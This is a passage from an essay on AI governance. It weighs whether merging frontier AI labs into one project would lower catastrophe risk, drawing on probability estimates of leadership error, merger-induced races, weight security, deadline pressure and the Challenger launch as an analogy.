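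Another worry about a single project is that everything would depend on one leadership's judgment, but this can be an advantage when any one developer's mistake could cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose any leadership has a 20 percent chance of making a fatal mistake, and mistakes are independent. With one project, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With three labs, the chance that at least one makes a fatal mistake is 49 percent. The three would be as safe as one only if they caught about 64 percent of each other's fatal mistakes in time.

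If three labs share the same mistaken belief, having all three helps less but also adds less danger. If a mistake can be undone, several labs with separate leaders are clearly better than one, because customers and staff can move to the lab that was right. A single project would need to replace that choice with independent reviewers who can see its evidence and delay its decisions. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold once the project was very powerful, because they would depend on policy, whereas separate labs have to compete to survive.

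The prospect of a merger could also start a race. If labs expect to receive votes, shares and senior posts according to how advanced they are on the day of the merger, each has a reason to hurry until then. Fisheries have the same problem when governments announce that future quotas will depend on recent catches, and boats fish more to build up a record. Negotiators could prevent much of the race between labs by agreeing on equal shares, or by dividing control according to the labs' positions on a past date. A lab that has pulled ahead since that date will probably object to using it.

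### When a merger would reduce haste

A merger would do most for safety if it included every developer that could plausibly win the race or cause a shared disaster. With strong defenses, fewer developers would need to be included, because a small lab's failure would harm fewer people. Without such defenses, a national project would leave out its most important rivals. An international project like the one Forethought has sketched could include those rivals, but governments would have to trust each other enough to join, and with that much trust they might also be able to agree on a common rule.

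If a major rival stays outside the merged project, the project needs a lead long enough to finish the necessary safety work even after its rivals respond. It also needs good security, because a rival that can steal the weights can erase the lead. The project's leaders must also believe the lead is that long, because they will rush if they think a rival is close, even if they are wrong. If the rival is hostile, a moderate lead may be worse than a smaller or larger one.

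Even if every developer joined a single project, a deadline could undo the benefit. In Gan's model, a lone project that may take at most 12 months longer than racing labs would run a 47 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent without that limit. A president who wants a result before an election, or investors who want their money back, could impose such a limit even if the project had no rival. The project would be more likely to wait if people who gain nothing from an early launch had the power to postpone it. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger to *Challenger* but could only advise against launching.
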